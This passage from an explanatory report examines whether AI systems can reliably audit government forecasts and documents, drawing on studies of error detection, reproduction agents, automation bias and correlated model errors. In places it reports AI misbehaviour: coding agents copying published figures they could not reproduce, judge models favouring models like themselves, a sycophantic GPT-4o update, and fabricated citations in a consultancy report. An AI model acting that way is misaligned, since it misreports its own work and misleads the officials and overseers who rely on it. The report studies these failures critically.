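Grunberg also quotes the magazine as saying that its record is good when it is "moderately out-of-consensus", and that its more outlandish predictions are more often wrong. He doesn't mention the AI audit, so the remark may be based on something else. It is also hard to interpret without probabilities, since events that a forecaster rightly calls unlikely should mostly not happen.

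This kind of audit would be more convincing if the AI extracted each prediction, with a deadline and a probability, from the text alone, and a separate process then looked up the outcome. Since the model's training data may still include the outcome, people should check a sample of its interpretations. The auditor should also publish the full list of extracted predictions so that readers can see which ones it left out.

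### Forecasts that assume current law

Government forecasts usually name a figure and a year, which avoids the problem of vague wording. But many, like the Congressional Budget Office's projections, assume that current law will stay in place, and legislatures often change it.

Suppose a temporary tax cut is due to expire soon. A budget office assumes that it will, as the law says, and projects a deficit of $900 billion. An AI system asked to forecast the deficit predicts that Congress will extend the tax cut at a cost of $200 billion, and answers $1,100 billion. Congress does extend it, and the deficit comes to $1,150 billion.

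| | Budget office | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 900 | 1,100 |
| Miss against the actual deficit of 1,150 | 250 | 50 |
| Forecast without the extension | 900 | 900 |
| Miss against the deficit without the extension, 950 | 50 | 50 |

The AI and the office made the same forecast of spending and revenue under existing law. The AI looks five times as accurate on the raw figures only because it predicted what Congress would do. Ministers may well want such a prediction, but it isn't evidence that the office made a mistake.

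CBO's accuracy reports handle this by removing the estimated effects of later laws from the comparison. This is fairer than using the unadjusted error, but it depends on estimates that CBO mostly made itself. If the tax cut in the example really cost $260 billion, the deficit without it would have been $890 billion. The office's projection would then have been $10 billion too high, rather than $50 billion too low as the first adjustment indicated. An AI checker could usefully rerun the comparison with a range of costs for each major law.

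Scoring a budget projection only against the outcome counts the whole difference as the forecaster's error, including the effects of later legislation. In January 2001, CBO projected surpluses of about $5.6 trillion over the following ten years, but the government ran large deficits instead. Tax cuts, wars and emergency spending that Congress approved later account for much of the difference. Recessions and errors in the original projection account for the rest.

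CBO also reviews its economic forecasts and compares them with the administration's and with an average of private forecasts. An AI forecast could be added to that comparison. Even this comparison is imperfect, because private forecasters can account for changes in the law that they expect, while CBO cannot.

The cleanest solution is to ask the AI for two forecasts, one that assumes current law and one of what will actually happen, and to have it list the legal changes that explain the difference. The current-law forecast is the one to compare with the official projection, while the other can be scored directly against events. If the law changes, nobody can observe what would have happened without the change, so any score for the current-law forecast will depend on an estimate of that outcome.

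A forecast can also affect the outcome. If a projection of soaring debt leads Congress to raise taxes, and the debt doesn't soar as a result, the projection looks wrong because Congress acted on it. Xu and colleagues count this feedback among the problems researchers still have to solve.

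## How often is an AI checker wrong, and do human reviewers notice?

Most claims in an official document are correct, so even a fairly accurate AI checker can flag more correct claims than wrong ones. Suppose a document makes 400 claims, 20 of them wrong. A checker that finds 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct claims produces 54 flags, of which only 16 are right. If it wrongly flags only 1% of the correct claims, it produces about 20 flags, of which 16 are right.

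| | 10% of sound claims flagged | 1% of sound claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found (of 20) | 16 | 16 |
| False alarms (of 380 sound claims) | 38 | about 4 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | about 80% |
| Errors missed | 4 | 4 |

Better detection would help much less. If a checker found all 20 errors but still flagged 10% of the sound claims, only 34% of its flags would be correct. That share also falls as a department's analysis improves. If only 4 of the 400 claims were wrong, a checker that caught 80% of errors and flagged 10% of sound claims would find about 3 errors and raise about 40 false alarms.

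A list of flagged claims can still be useful when only 30% of the flags are right. A reviewer who looks up all 54 flagged claims checks about one in seven of all the claims and finds four-fifths of the errors. But an official who treats every flag as an error will be wrong about 38 of them.

### Planted errors in research papers

Measuring how many errors a checker misses requires knowing how many there are. In a seeded-error test, researchers therefore plant known mistakes in documents and count how many the checker finds. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test by Liu and Shah, who planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers. Language models found 7 of the errors.

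Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. The models had scored at or near the maximum on an earlier, more basic set of errors, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text. A detection rate therefore depends on which errors the tester chooses as well as on the checker.

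Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. An impact assessment that leaves out an option without saying so would pose the same problem.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. The original papers had flaws of their own, so some of the other comments may have been correct, but nobody checked them. Pooling the output of all the systems raised the number of errors caught to 93. However, the eleven systems that Litvak ranks made 3,641 comments in total, or about 360 per paper, including duplicates.

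Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, reported a similar best score in a test across eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. They planted errors in formulas, claims, reasoning and experimental design. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors when given each paper with a single prompt, and 71.6% as part of a system that read one passage at a time and kept a running summary of definitions and claims. The system helped most with faulty reasoning, where detection rose from 36.8% to 68.4%.

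The public can also use the system online. Users have cast 1.44 positive votes on its comments for every negative one, so about four votes in ten were negative. The most common complaints were about false alarms and nitpicks.

Measuring false alarms properly takes a lot of work because an expert has to examine every flag. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) avoids this by using 83 papers that contain 91 known errors and counting any flag that does not match a known error as false. The researchers thought that models would very rarely find genuine errors outside the list, but other evidence suggests that this assumption is risky, at least for small mistakes.

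In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues tested a checker built on GPT-5 that looks only for objective mistakes in AI research papers, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text. A second model reviews each flag and removes those it considers false. The checker found 60% of 90 planted errors. On 60 published papers it raised 316 flags, and human readers confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. The other 53 average less than one false alarm per paper. If a paper contains about 200 checkable statements, the checker wrongly flags fewer than 1% of the correct ones.

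The test probably overstates how often the checker's flags are right. The researchers judged the flags themselves, and they sampled only papers in which the checker had already reported a potentially serious mistake. Those papers probably contain more errors than average, and a flag is more likely to be right where errors are common.

Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The readers considered 86 of them substantive, but the checker had rated 24 of those 86 as minor. When Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on 2,500 papers, it flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. A newspaper that ran a similar tool on a department's impact assessments might report that nearly all contain errors. Even if true, that could mislead readers about how serious the errors were. Kaurov and Oreskes, in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, have the same worry about science. They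 expect an AI audit to find some fraud and many more routine errors, and they fear that disinformation campaigns will exploit the findings because an AI auditor seems impartial.

*sciwrite-lint* (2026) presents a reference-checking program that found 67 of 68 planted fake citations and broken cross-references, with no false alarms. On 27 real papers, though, it produced 1,755 findings, about 65 per paper. The researchers had another AI model judge 379 of the top findings, and it rated 14% true, 60% false and 26% uncertain. That model may also have made mistakes.

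The planted errors were ones that software can find mechanically, such as a citation with no matching entry in the bibliography. Most false alarms came from PDF papers whose references lacked a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication, so the program had to search by title. Official documents also cite many reports without DOIs. Most of the program's findings concerned whether a cited work exists, which is much simpler to check than whether it supports the claim.

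### Redoing published results

When researchers publish their data and code, a checker can rerun the analysis instead of only reading about it. AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps, can attempt this by installing software, running code and fixing what breaks. Until recently, they did it poorly. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), agents graded the reproducibility of social science papers on a four-point scale. The best existing agent was right 21.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

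Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested newer agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% right and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. Codex often failed because of software problems, such as missing packages, and gave no answer on 17.8% of the tasks.

The test included no published numbers that were wrong. People had already reproduced all the results except ten, which nobody could reproduce because data or code was missing. The test therefore can't show how often an agent catches a wrong number, but it gives an idea of the false-alarm rate. In about 7% of cases, Claude Code failed to get a published result that the researchers had reproduced by hand. An auditor might mistake such a mismatch for an error in the original. In the 400-claim example, that rate would mean about 27 false alarms.

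The right answer on the ten impossible tasks was that the result could not be reproduced. The agents' scores depended heavily on what else they had been given.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and the published paper | 63.3% | 90% |
| Code, data, the paper and a prompt to match its results | 70% | 60% |

With the paper available, the agents sometimes copied the expected number from it instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. Alizadeh and colleagues also blame the prompt's instruction to choose results that "most closely align" with the paper. That seems right for Codex. But Claude Code did no worse with this prompt than with the paper alone, so seeing the paper may explain its whole decline. The figures are rough, since they come from ten tasks with three runs of each.

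A department creates the same conditions when it sends an auditor its model and finished report and asks the auditor to confirm the figures. Although giving the agent the report slightly raised its accuracy on the tasks that were possible, the auditor should withhold the published results until the agent has produced its own, for the same reason that a rival forecaster shouldn't see the official forecast first.

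Often the code is unavailable and the checker has to rebuild the analysis from a description. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this task using 48 economics and political science papers and their original data. The three best agents got the direction of an effect right 85% to 91% of the time. People had already confirmed that the papers were reproducible, so treating each mismatch as an error in the paper would have produced many false alarms. The mismatches came mostly from papers that described their methods incompletely, which is worth reporting to a department as a documentation gap rather than a wrong result.

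An AI checker's stated confidence needs testing before reviewers use it to decide which findings to check. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked five versions of OpenAI's coding agent for their confidence after each reproduction task. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%. Their confidence was no better than random guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. It fell when the agents ran into software errors, even though those errors had no relation to whether the final answer was right.

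None of these studies used government documents, so their results carry over only in part.

| Study | Closest task for an auditor | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | Reviewing the methods of an official evaluation | Psychology papers follow a standard format |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Checking the reasoning in a technical annex | An annex may rely on data or models that readers cannot see |
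| Bianchi and colleagues | Checking formulas and comparing tables with text | The checker ignores matters of judgement |
| *sciwrite-lint* | Tracing references | Official sources include internal and unpublished material |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Rerunning a department's model | Departments often keep their code and data private |
| Kohler and colleagues | Rebuilding an estimate from its published method | The agents had the original data |

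The match is closest for sums, tables and statistical results. No study here tested whether an AI system can tell a defensible assumption from an indefensible one, a task for which the Regulatory Policy Committee found its tool inadequate.

### Veterans Affairs and Deloitte

In 2025, the Trump administration prepared to cancel contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to US military veterans. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, quickly built an AI tool to find services the VA could do without. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that he had no experience of health care or government. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable".

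Some of its errors were factual. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the repeated figure and known that something was wrong.

The instructions caused a different kind of error. Lavingia told the model to flag anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", and it flagged a contract for internet service, which hospitals need. ProPublica judged that neither he nor the model had the knowledge to make such decisions. Reading the contract more accurately wouldn't have prevented this error, because such contracts don't describe what would happen to a hospital without internet service. Lavingia told ProPublica he was "sure mistakes were made."

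In its defence, the VA said that staff reviewed contracts internally before deciding on them, according to the AI Incident Database's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists, puts the number of cancelled contracts at about 600 so far. That is far fewer than 2,000, so reviewers may have rejected many of the tool's suggestions. But the figures don't show how many of the 600 the tool had flagged, or how many flags the reviewers examined.

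Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the VA's stonewalling gave no reason to trust that anyone had done the necessary checks. ProPublica also reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. A record of each flag, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it would have settled much of this argument.

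In Australia the same year, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that a report by the consulting firm Deloitte cited works that did not exist, including a book supposedly by a professor at his own university. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had written the report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, about a system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The firm corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and refunded part of its fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed.

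The Deloitte report was meant to check a government system, and the department had already published it when Rudge found the errors. Reviewers at the firm and the department had either not looked up the references or not noticed the problem. Rudge's knowledge of the field helped him, but anyone with a library catalogue could have confirmed what he found. The VA's reviewers had no similarly quick way to check whether a hospital could manage without a contract.

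### Do people catch the checker's mistakes?

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that automation bias can lead reviewers to follow incorrect advice and to miss problems the machine did not flag. In the 400-claim example, a reviewer might accept some of the 38 false alarms. The 4 missed errors are harder to guard against because nothing draws the reviewer's attention to them. Someone who would once have read the whole document may now read only the flagged passages.

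A large randomised trial suggests that this second danger is real. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results and find coding errors. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, teams that could use ChatGPT reproduced 91%, and teams that had to leave the work to ChatGPT reproduced 37%. The teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors than the teams that could use it.

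The trial in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it is old by the standards of AI. The AI-led teams were not allowed to read the paper, data or code themselves. Given how well coding agents now perform, the 37% figure is a poor guide to what AI can do alone today.

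The assisted teams' weaker search for errors may be a more lasting problem if it came from how people divided their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), an older review by Parasuraman and Manzey explains automation bias this way. But the trial doesn't establish the cause, and the assisted teams may have spent time on ChatGPT that the others spent reading code.

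Newer agents save time. In a smaller randomised study, Nadgir and colleagues had five evaluators try to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with a coding agent and sometimes without. The sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long, and five of those 25 sessions reached the three-hour limit, while none of the sessions with an agent did. The agents also got past some obstacles that stopped people, such as missing or broken files. But the evaluators were among the study's authors, and the study did not assess whether the final answers were correct, so it doesn't show whether people with a good agent notice more errors or only finish sooner.

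How much people over-rely on AI also depends on who they are and what they have at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who earned more by working fast and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Three other studies with experts on realistic tasks did find bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker.

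This is encouraging for audit institutions, whose staff know their subject and put their names to the results, but less so for a minister's office that wants a quick second opinion on an unfamiliar topic. The comparison can't show whether expertise, motivation or task difficulty matters most, because several things differed at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

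### Explanations and the cost of checking

Requiring the checker to give explanations has mixed results, because a language model can write a fluent explanation for a false alarm as easily as for a real error. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The summary also reports that people who received fluent help with knowledge work felt they understood a lot but learned the least.

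Some of an AI checker's explanations of problems in an impact assessment are easier to test than others. A reviewer can test "Table 4 gives the cost as £12 million and page 31 gives it as £21 million" in a minute. "The assumed rate of take-up appears optimistic given the evidence from comparable schemes" sounds just as authoritative, but to test it the reviewer has to find the schemes and decide whether they are comparable. A busy reviewer will be tempted to accept it. Three more paragraphs of reasoning would make it more persuasive but no easier to test, so it would be more useful to name one scheme and quote its take-up rate.

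Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. An auditor would read the document and list its problems before opening the checker's list. Doing this every time would use up most of the time the checker saves, but an audit team could do it for the most important sections or a random sample of documents. Any errors the auditor found and the checker missed would also help show how much the checker overlooks.

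Too many flags can overwhelm even a careful reviewer. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, which would take a reviewer more than four hours to check at five minutes each. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes research teams that used several AI tools to produce papers under a deadline. The tools generated material faster than the teams could evaluate it together. Team members also worked in private sessions with the AI, which made it harder for the others to follow what they had done.

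In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues that agencies should produce no more AI output than their staff can review. Ascher also argues that agencies should not use a model where verifying its answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court case, but can hardly check a conclusion that it is consistent with all relevant precedent.

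An AI checker's objections are more useful than its approval. A reviewer can judge an objection by looking up the passage behind it, but would have to check the whole document again to verify that it contains no errors. GPT-5.5 missed more than a quarter of the planted errors in each of two tests, one by Litvak and one by Nguyen and colleagues, so readers have little reason to trust an assessment because a department says it "passed" an AI check.

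## Does an AI checker add an independent view or repeat existing consensus and bias?

An AI checker's approval can also be weak evidence because the model may have learned the official view in training. For example, a finance ministry might have claimed for years that each pound of tax relief for research brings in two pounds of private research spending. Newspapers, consultants and academics have repeated the figure, and their writing is in the model's training data. When the ministry uses the figure in a new impact assessment, the model rates it as plausible and can cite a dozen articles that support it. But if those articles all took the figure from the ministry, the model's agreement adds nothing to the ministry's own evidence.

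An AI checker's agreement is informative only if the checker would probably have objected to a wrong figure. Suppose a reader thinks a figure has a 70% chance of being right. If the checker accepts 90% of right figures and 20% of wrong ones, its agreement raises that chance to 91%. If it instead accepts 80% of wrong figures, because they appeared so often in its training data, its agreement raises the chance only to 72%.

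Familiarity matters little when a program adds up a column of costs, because the total is the same whatever the model was trained on. It does more harm when the checker has to judge whether an assumption is reasonable or a conclusion too confident, because the checker relies heavily on its training for that. The problem could also grow if officials draft reports with AI and developers train later models on those reports, since each generation of models would then learn partly from the one before. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn that such feedback loops can narrow the range of ideas that both people and AI systems draw on.

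### How many checkers are five models worth?

Averaging several models' answers can partly cancel out their errors, but most of that benefit disappears if the models tend to make the same mistakes, which are called correlated errors.

A formula shows how much is left. Suppose *n* checkers each estimate a number, their errors all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together. The average of the *n* estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent checkers would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent checkers:

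*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For five models with ρ = 0.6, this is 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5 checkers.

| Correlation (ρ) | 5 models count as | 30 models count as | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 30.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When the correlation between models is 0.6, going from five models to thirty adds the equivalent of less than a fifth of one independent checker. Keeping five models and lowering the correlation to 0.3 adds much more.

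The formula is a little optimistic, because it leaves out any constant bias that all the models share. If every model overstates the benefits of new railways by 10%, the average will too, however many models contribute. The formula is meant for averages of numbers, such as forecasts and cost estimates, so it is only a rough guide when models vote on whether a passage is wrong.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

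Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, applied this formula to about 2.5 million answers they collected from 15 models on 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. The errors of two different models correlated at 0.59, so thirty such models would count as 1.65 independent ones. Asking one model repeatedly helped even less. Its errors correlated at 0.91, and averaging thirty of its answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question.

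In the same experiment, copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds. The spread of their answers shrank by 93%, but the error they shared did not change. An official who saw only the final answers might mistake their close agreement for evidence that they were right.

Those models were small, and Fortuna and Bertalanič could not tell whether the shared errors came from similar training text or from the questions themselves. But larger models may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had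 different designs.

That 60% is a rate of agreement, so it can't go into the formula as ρ. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to the judgement a reviewer makes. For two typical models from different companies, their differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65.

Taking a vote among models can even discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them. An auditor who keeps only the objections that most models raise will throw away some good ones. Keeping every objection would overwhelm the auditor with comments, as Litvak's test on psychology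 papers showed.

AI models from different companies also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions with known outcomes. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

| Task | Correlation between models' errors | Five such models count as |
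|---|---|---|
| Rough numerical estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| Résumé ratings (Kim and colleagues) | about 0.65 | 1.4 |
| Yes-or-no forecasts (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The last figure overstates how similarly the models reason, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If one forecaster answered 40% to every question and another answered 60%, their errors would have a correlation of 1, even though they disagreed every time. Flaws in the human ratings raise the résumé figure in a similar way. The estimates are still high enough that a department shouldn't describe agreement among three models as three independent reviews.

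### When one model marks another's work

Similarity also matters if a department drafts an assessment with one model and an auditor checks it with another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84, and an effect remained after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy.

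Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself. It also underrates more accurate models, because it cannot recognise the right answer to a question it would have got wrong. The overrating was especially large for models from the judge's own company. An auditor should therefore find out which model the department used and choose one from another company, though some shared errors will remain.

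Similarity between models could also limit the search for missing alternatives. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and found average similarities of 71% to 82% between answers from different models. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

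In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, so it is unknown how similar people's answers would have been. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

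The river metaphor appeared in about 80% of the 750 answers, but some answers listed several metaphors, and most of the rare ones appeared only in those lists. A checker that asks each model for the best alternative to a policy may therefore get the same common answer every time. It should instead ask for a long list, including options that few governments have tried, and then have a person discard the bad ones. Whether this works as well for policy options as for metaphors is untested.

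### The author's name and the user's opinion

A model's verdict on a text can depend on the stated author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once with no source and nine times with different stated sources, such as "a person", a person from a named country or a particular AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

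With no source given, average agreement was above 90%. All four models agreed less when the researchers attributed the statement to a person from China. The largest drop was in DeepSeek's Chinese model, about 6% overall and 24% on international politics. It gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese author should support Beijing's position, so its rating no longer depended only on the argument.

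The experiment did not include a government as the author, so applying its results to official documents is an inference. The direction of the effect is also unclear, because a model might rate a cost estimate as more reliable if a treasury produced it, or as less reliable because the treasury may be defending its own policy. An auditor can find out by running the check twice, once on the original and once on a copy without the department's name, logo and ministerial foreword. If the findings differ, the name is affecting the result. However, a model may still identify the department from the subject and style, and it sometimes needs the author's identity to apply the right rules.

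The user's opinion can have a similar effect. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and Yang and colleagues list it among the unintended harms of AI. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The coding agents that copied published results they couldn't reproduce may also have been responding to what the user seemed to expect.

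An AI checker may repeat the view its user seems to hold, which is an obvious risk in a ministry. An official who asks a model to confirm that an assessment is robust has already suggested the answer, as has an opposition researcher who asks it to expose the flaws. A neutral request is better, but even the choice of document can reveal what the user hopes to find. One test is to submit the same assessment twice, once with a note from a supporter of the policy and once with a note from an opponent. Objections that appear both times are less likely to simply repeat the user's view.

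### Whose priorities does the model apply?

Some official documents set priorities, and a model reviewing them may apply its own. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (April 2026), Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. They ran each model six times per country and compared the results with approximate shares of actual European spending.

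All four models gave pensions a much smaller share than governments do, averaging about 15% compared with an actual 40% to 45%. They gave housing over four times its actual share and employment about twice its share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and jobs are prominent, more than they reflect government accounts.

Part of the gap arises because the models had to fund education, justice and the environment from the same budget, while the comparison figures for social spending leave these out. A rough correction is to keep only the five areas with figures in both sets and rescale each set to 100%.

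| Area | Models, as reported | Actual, as reported | Models, rescaled | Actual, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9.0% | 10% | 10% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2.0% | 15% | 2% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |

After this correction, the gaps for health and family spending almost disappear. Pensions still get about half their actual share, and housing gets about six times its actual share.

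The instructions may explain some of what remains. They mentioned youth unemployment and a housing crisis in Spain and housing shortages in Germany, so the models may have been responding to those problems. But the instructions also mentioned ageing populations in both countries, and pensions still weren't close to their actual share.

A difference from actual spending isn't necessarily a mistake. Governments spend heavily on pensions partly because of promises they made decades ago, and someone designing a budget from nothing might choose differently. But an AI checker with these priorities could label a normal pension budget excessive without identifying this as a value judgement. It would then be repeating public debate instead of the official view, the opposite of the problem at the start of this section.

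Using several models would only partly correct this. In Spain, the budget share for pensions ranged from 8% with GPT-4o to 26% with Claude, so the choice of model matters a lot, but every model erred in the same direction. Pairing an American model with a Chinese one would not be enough either, since Claude and DeepSeek had the most similar budgets, with a correlation of 0.99 in Spain. A single run can also mislead, since DeepSeek's share for health in Spain varied from 7% to 24% between runs.

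Such preferences can spread to the people who use the models. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a model with a political slant. Their budgets moved towards the model's slant, even when it conflicted with their own politics.

### Political leaning and cost-benefit analysis

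The evidence on political leaning is older. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe a 2024 study by Rozado, who gave eleven political questionnaires to 24 conversational models. These models, which had been trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences, leaned left. Models without that training gave inconsistent answers. Germani and Spitale cite research on reward models, which developers use to score a model's answers during training. Some reward models also leaned left, even when researchers trained them only on statements verified as true.

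Developers have since replaced the models that Rozado tested, so his results can't show how current ones lean. The US government now sets neutrality rules for the models it buys. A questionnaire about general political statements also can't show whether a model that leans left would review a cost estimate differently from one that leans right.

An AI checker is most likely to repeat existing consensus and bias through the value choices in cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a safety rule costs £450 million and prevents 50 deaths. If analysts value each death prevented at £10 million, the benefits exceed the costs by £50 million. If they use £8 million, the arithmetic is still correct, but the costs exceed the benefits by £50 million.

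Analysts also have to decide whether a pound is worth the same to everyone. A scheme that takes £100 million from households on average incomes and gives £80 million to poorer ones loses £20 million if every pound counts equally. If a pound counts double for the poorer households, the scheme gains £60 million. Other choices include whether to count benefits to people abroad and how to value a landscape that nobody buys or sells.

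A biased checker might challenge these choices selectively. It could call £8 million per death prevented outdated when that figure weakens the case for a rule, but accept £10 million without comment when that figure strengthens it. Each objection might look reasonable on its own, so a reader of one review would not see the pattern. An auditor could test for this bias by writing two assessments with the same numbers and weaknesses, one for tightening a rule and one for loosening it. An even-handed checker should raise about the same objections to both.

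### Can a checker become more independent?

Defenders of AI checking can fairly reply that human experts share assumptions too. Economists at a finance ministry and its audit office may have trained at the same universities and read the same journals. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025), which uses a European Central Bank survey, assumes that expert forecasts are often highly correlated. Agreement between intelligence agencies did not prevent the mistaken judgement about Iraq's weapons.

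Spiro's results give this reply some support. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters tended to be biased on the same subjects as the models, which suggests that the models learned these biases from people. But the comparison covers only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared in the later data. Spiro also cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of people in a crowd. With a correlation of 0.2, five people are equivalent to 2.8 independent forecasters, nearly twice as many as five models with a correlation of 0.6. Those people were not necessarily experts, and the correlations for people and models may not be measured in the same way.

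It would be more useful to know whether an AI checker is less likely to share a department's mistakes than the reviewer the department already has, but none of these studies measured that. Even a correlated second opinion adds something, since two equally accurate checkers with a correlation of 0.6 count as 1.25 independent checkers. That may be worth a few pounds, as long as nobody treats it as a full independent review.

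A second reply is that users can tell a model to argue the minority case, but there is little evidence that this works. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made answers more varied, but the task was writing metaphors, where no answer is wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each copy of a model different instructions for approaching a problem. The group's estimates improved slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of methods they had tried. Even if the method works, someone still has to judge which objections are sound.

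The best-supported reply is that using different models and evidence lowers the correlation. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of five models on 113 forecasting questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it from the best combination hurt performance most because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference, since each could largely replace the other. The researchers work for Mantic, a forecasting startup, and gave no margins of error.

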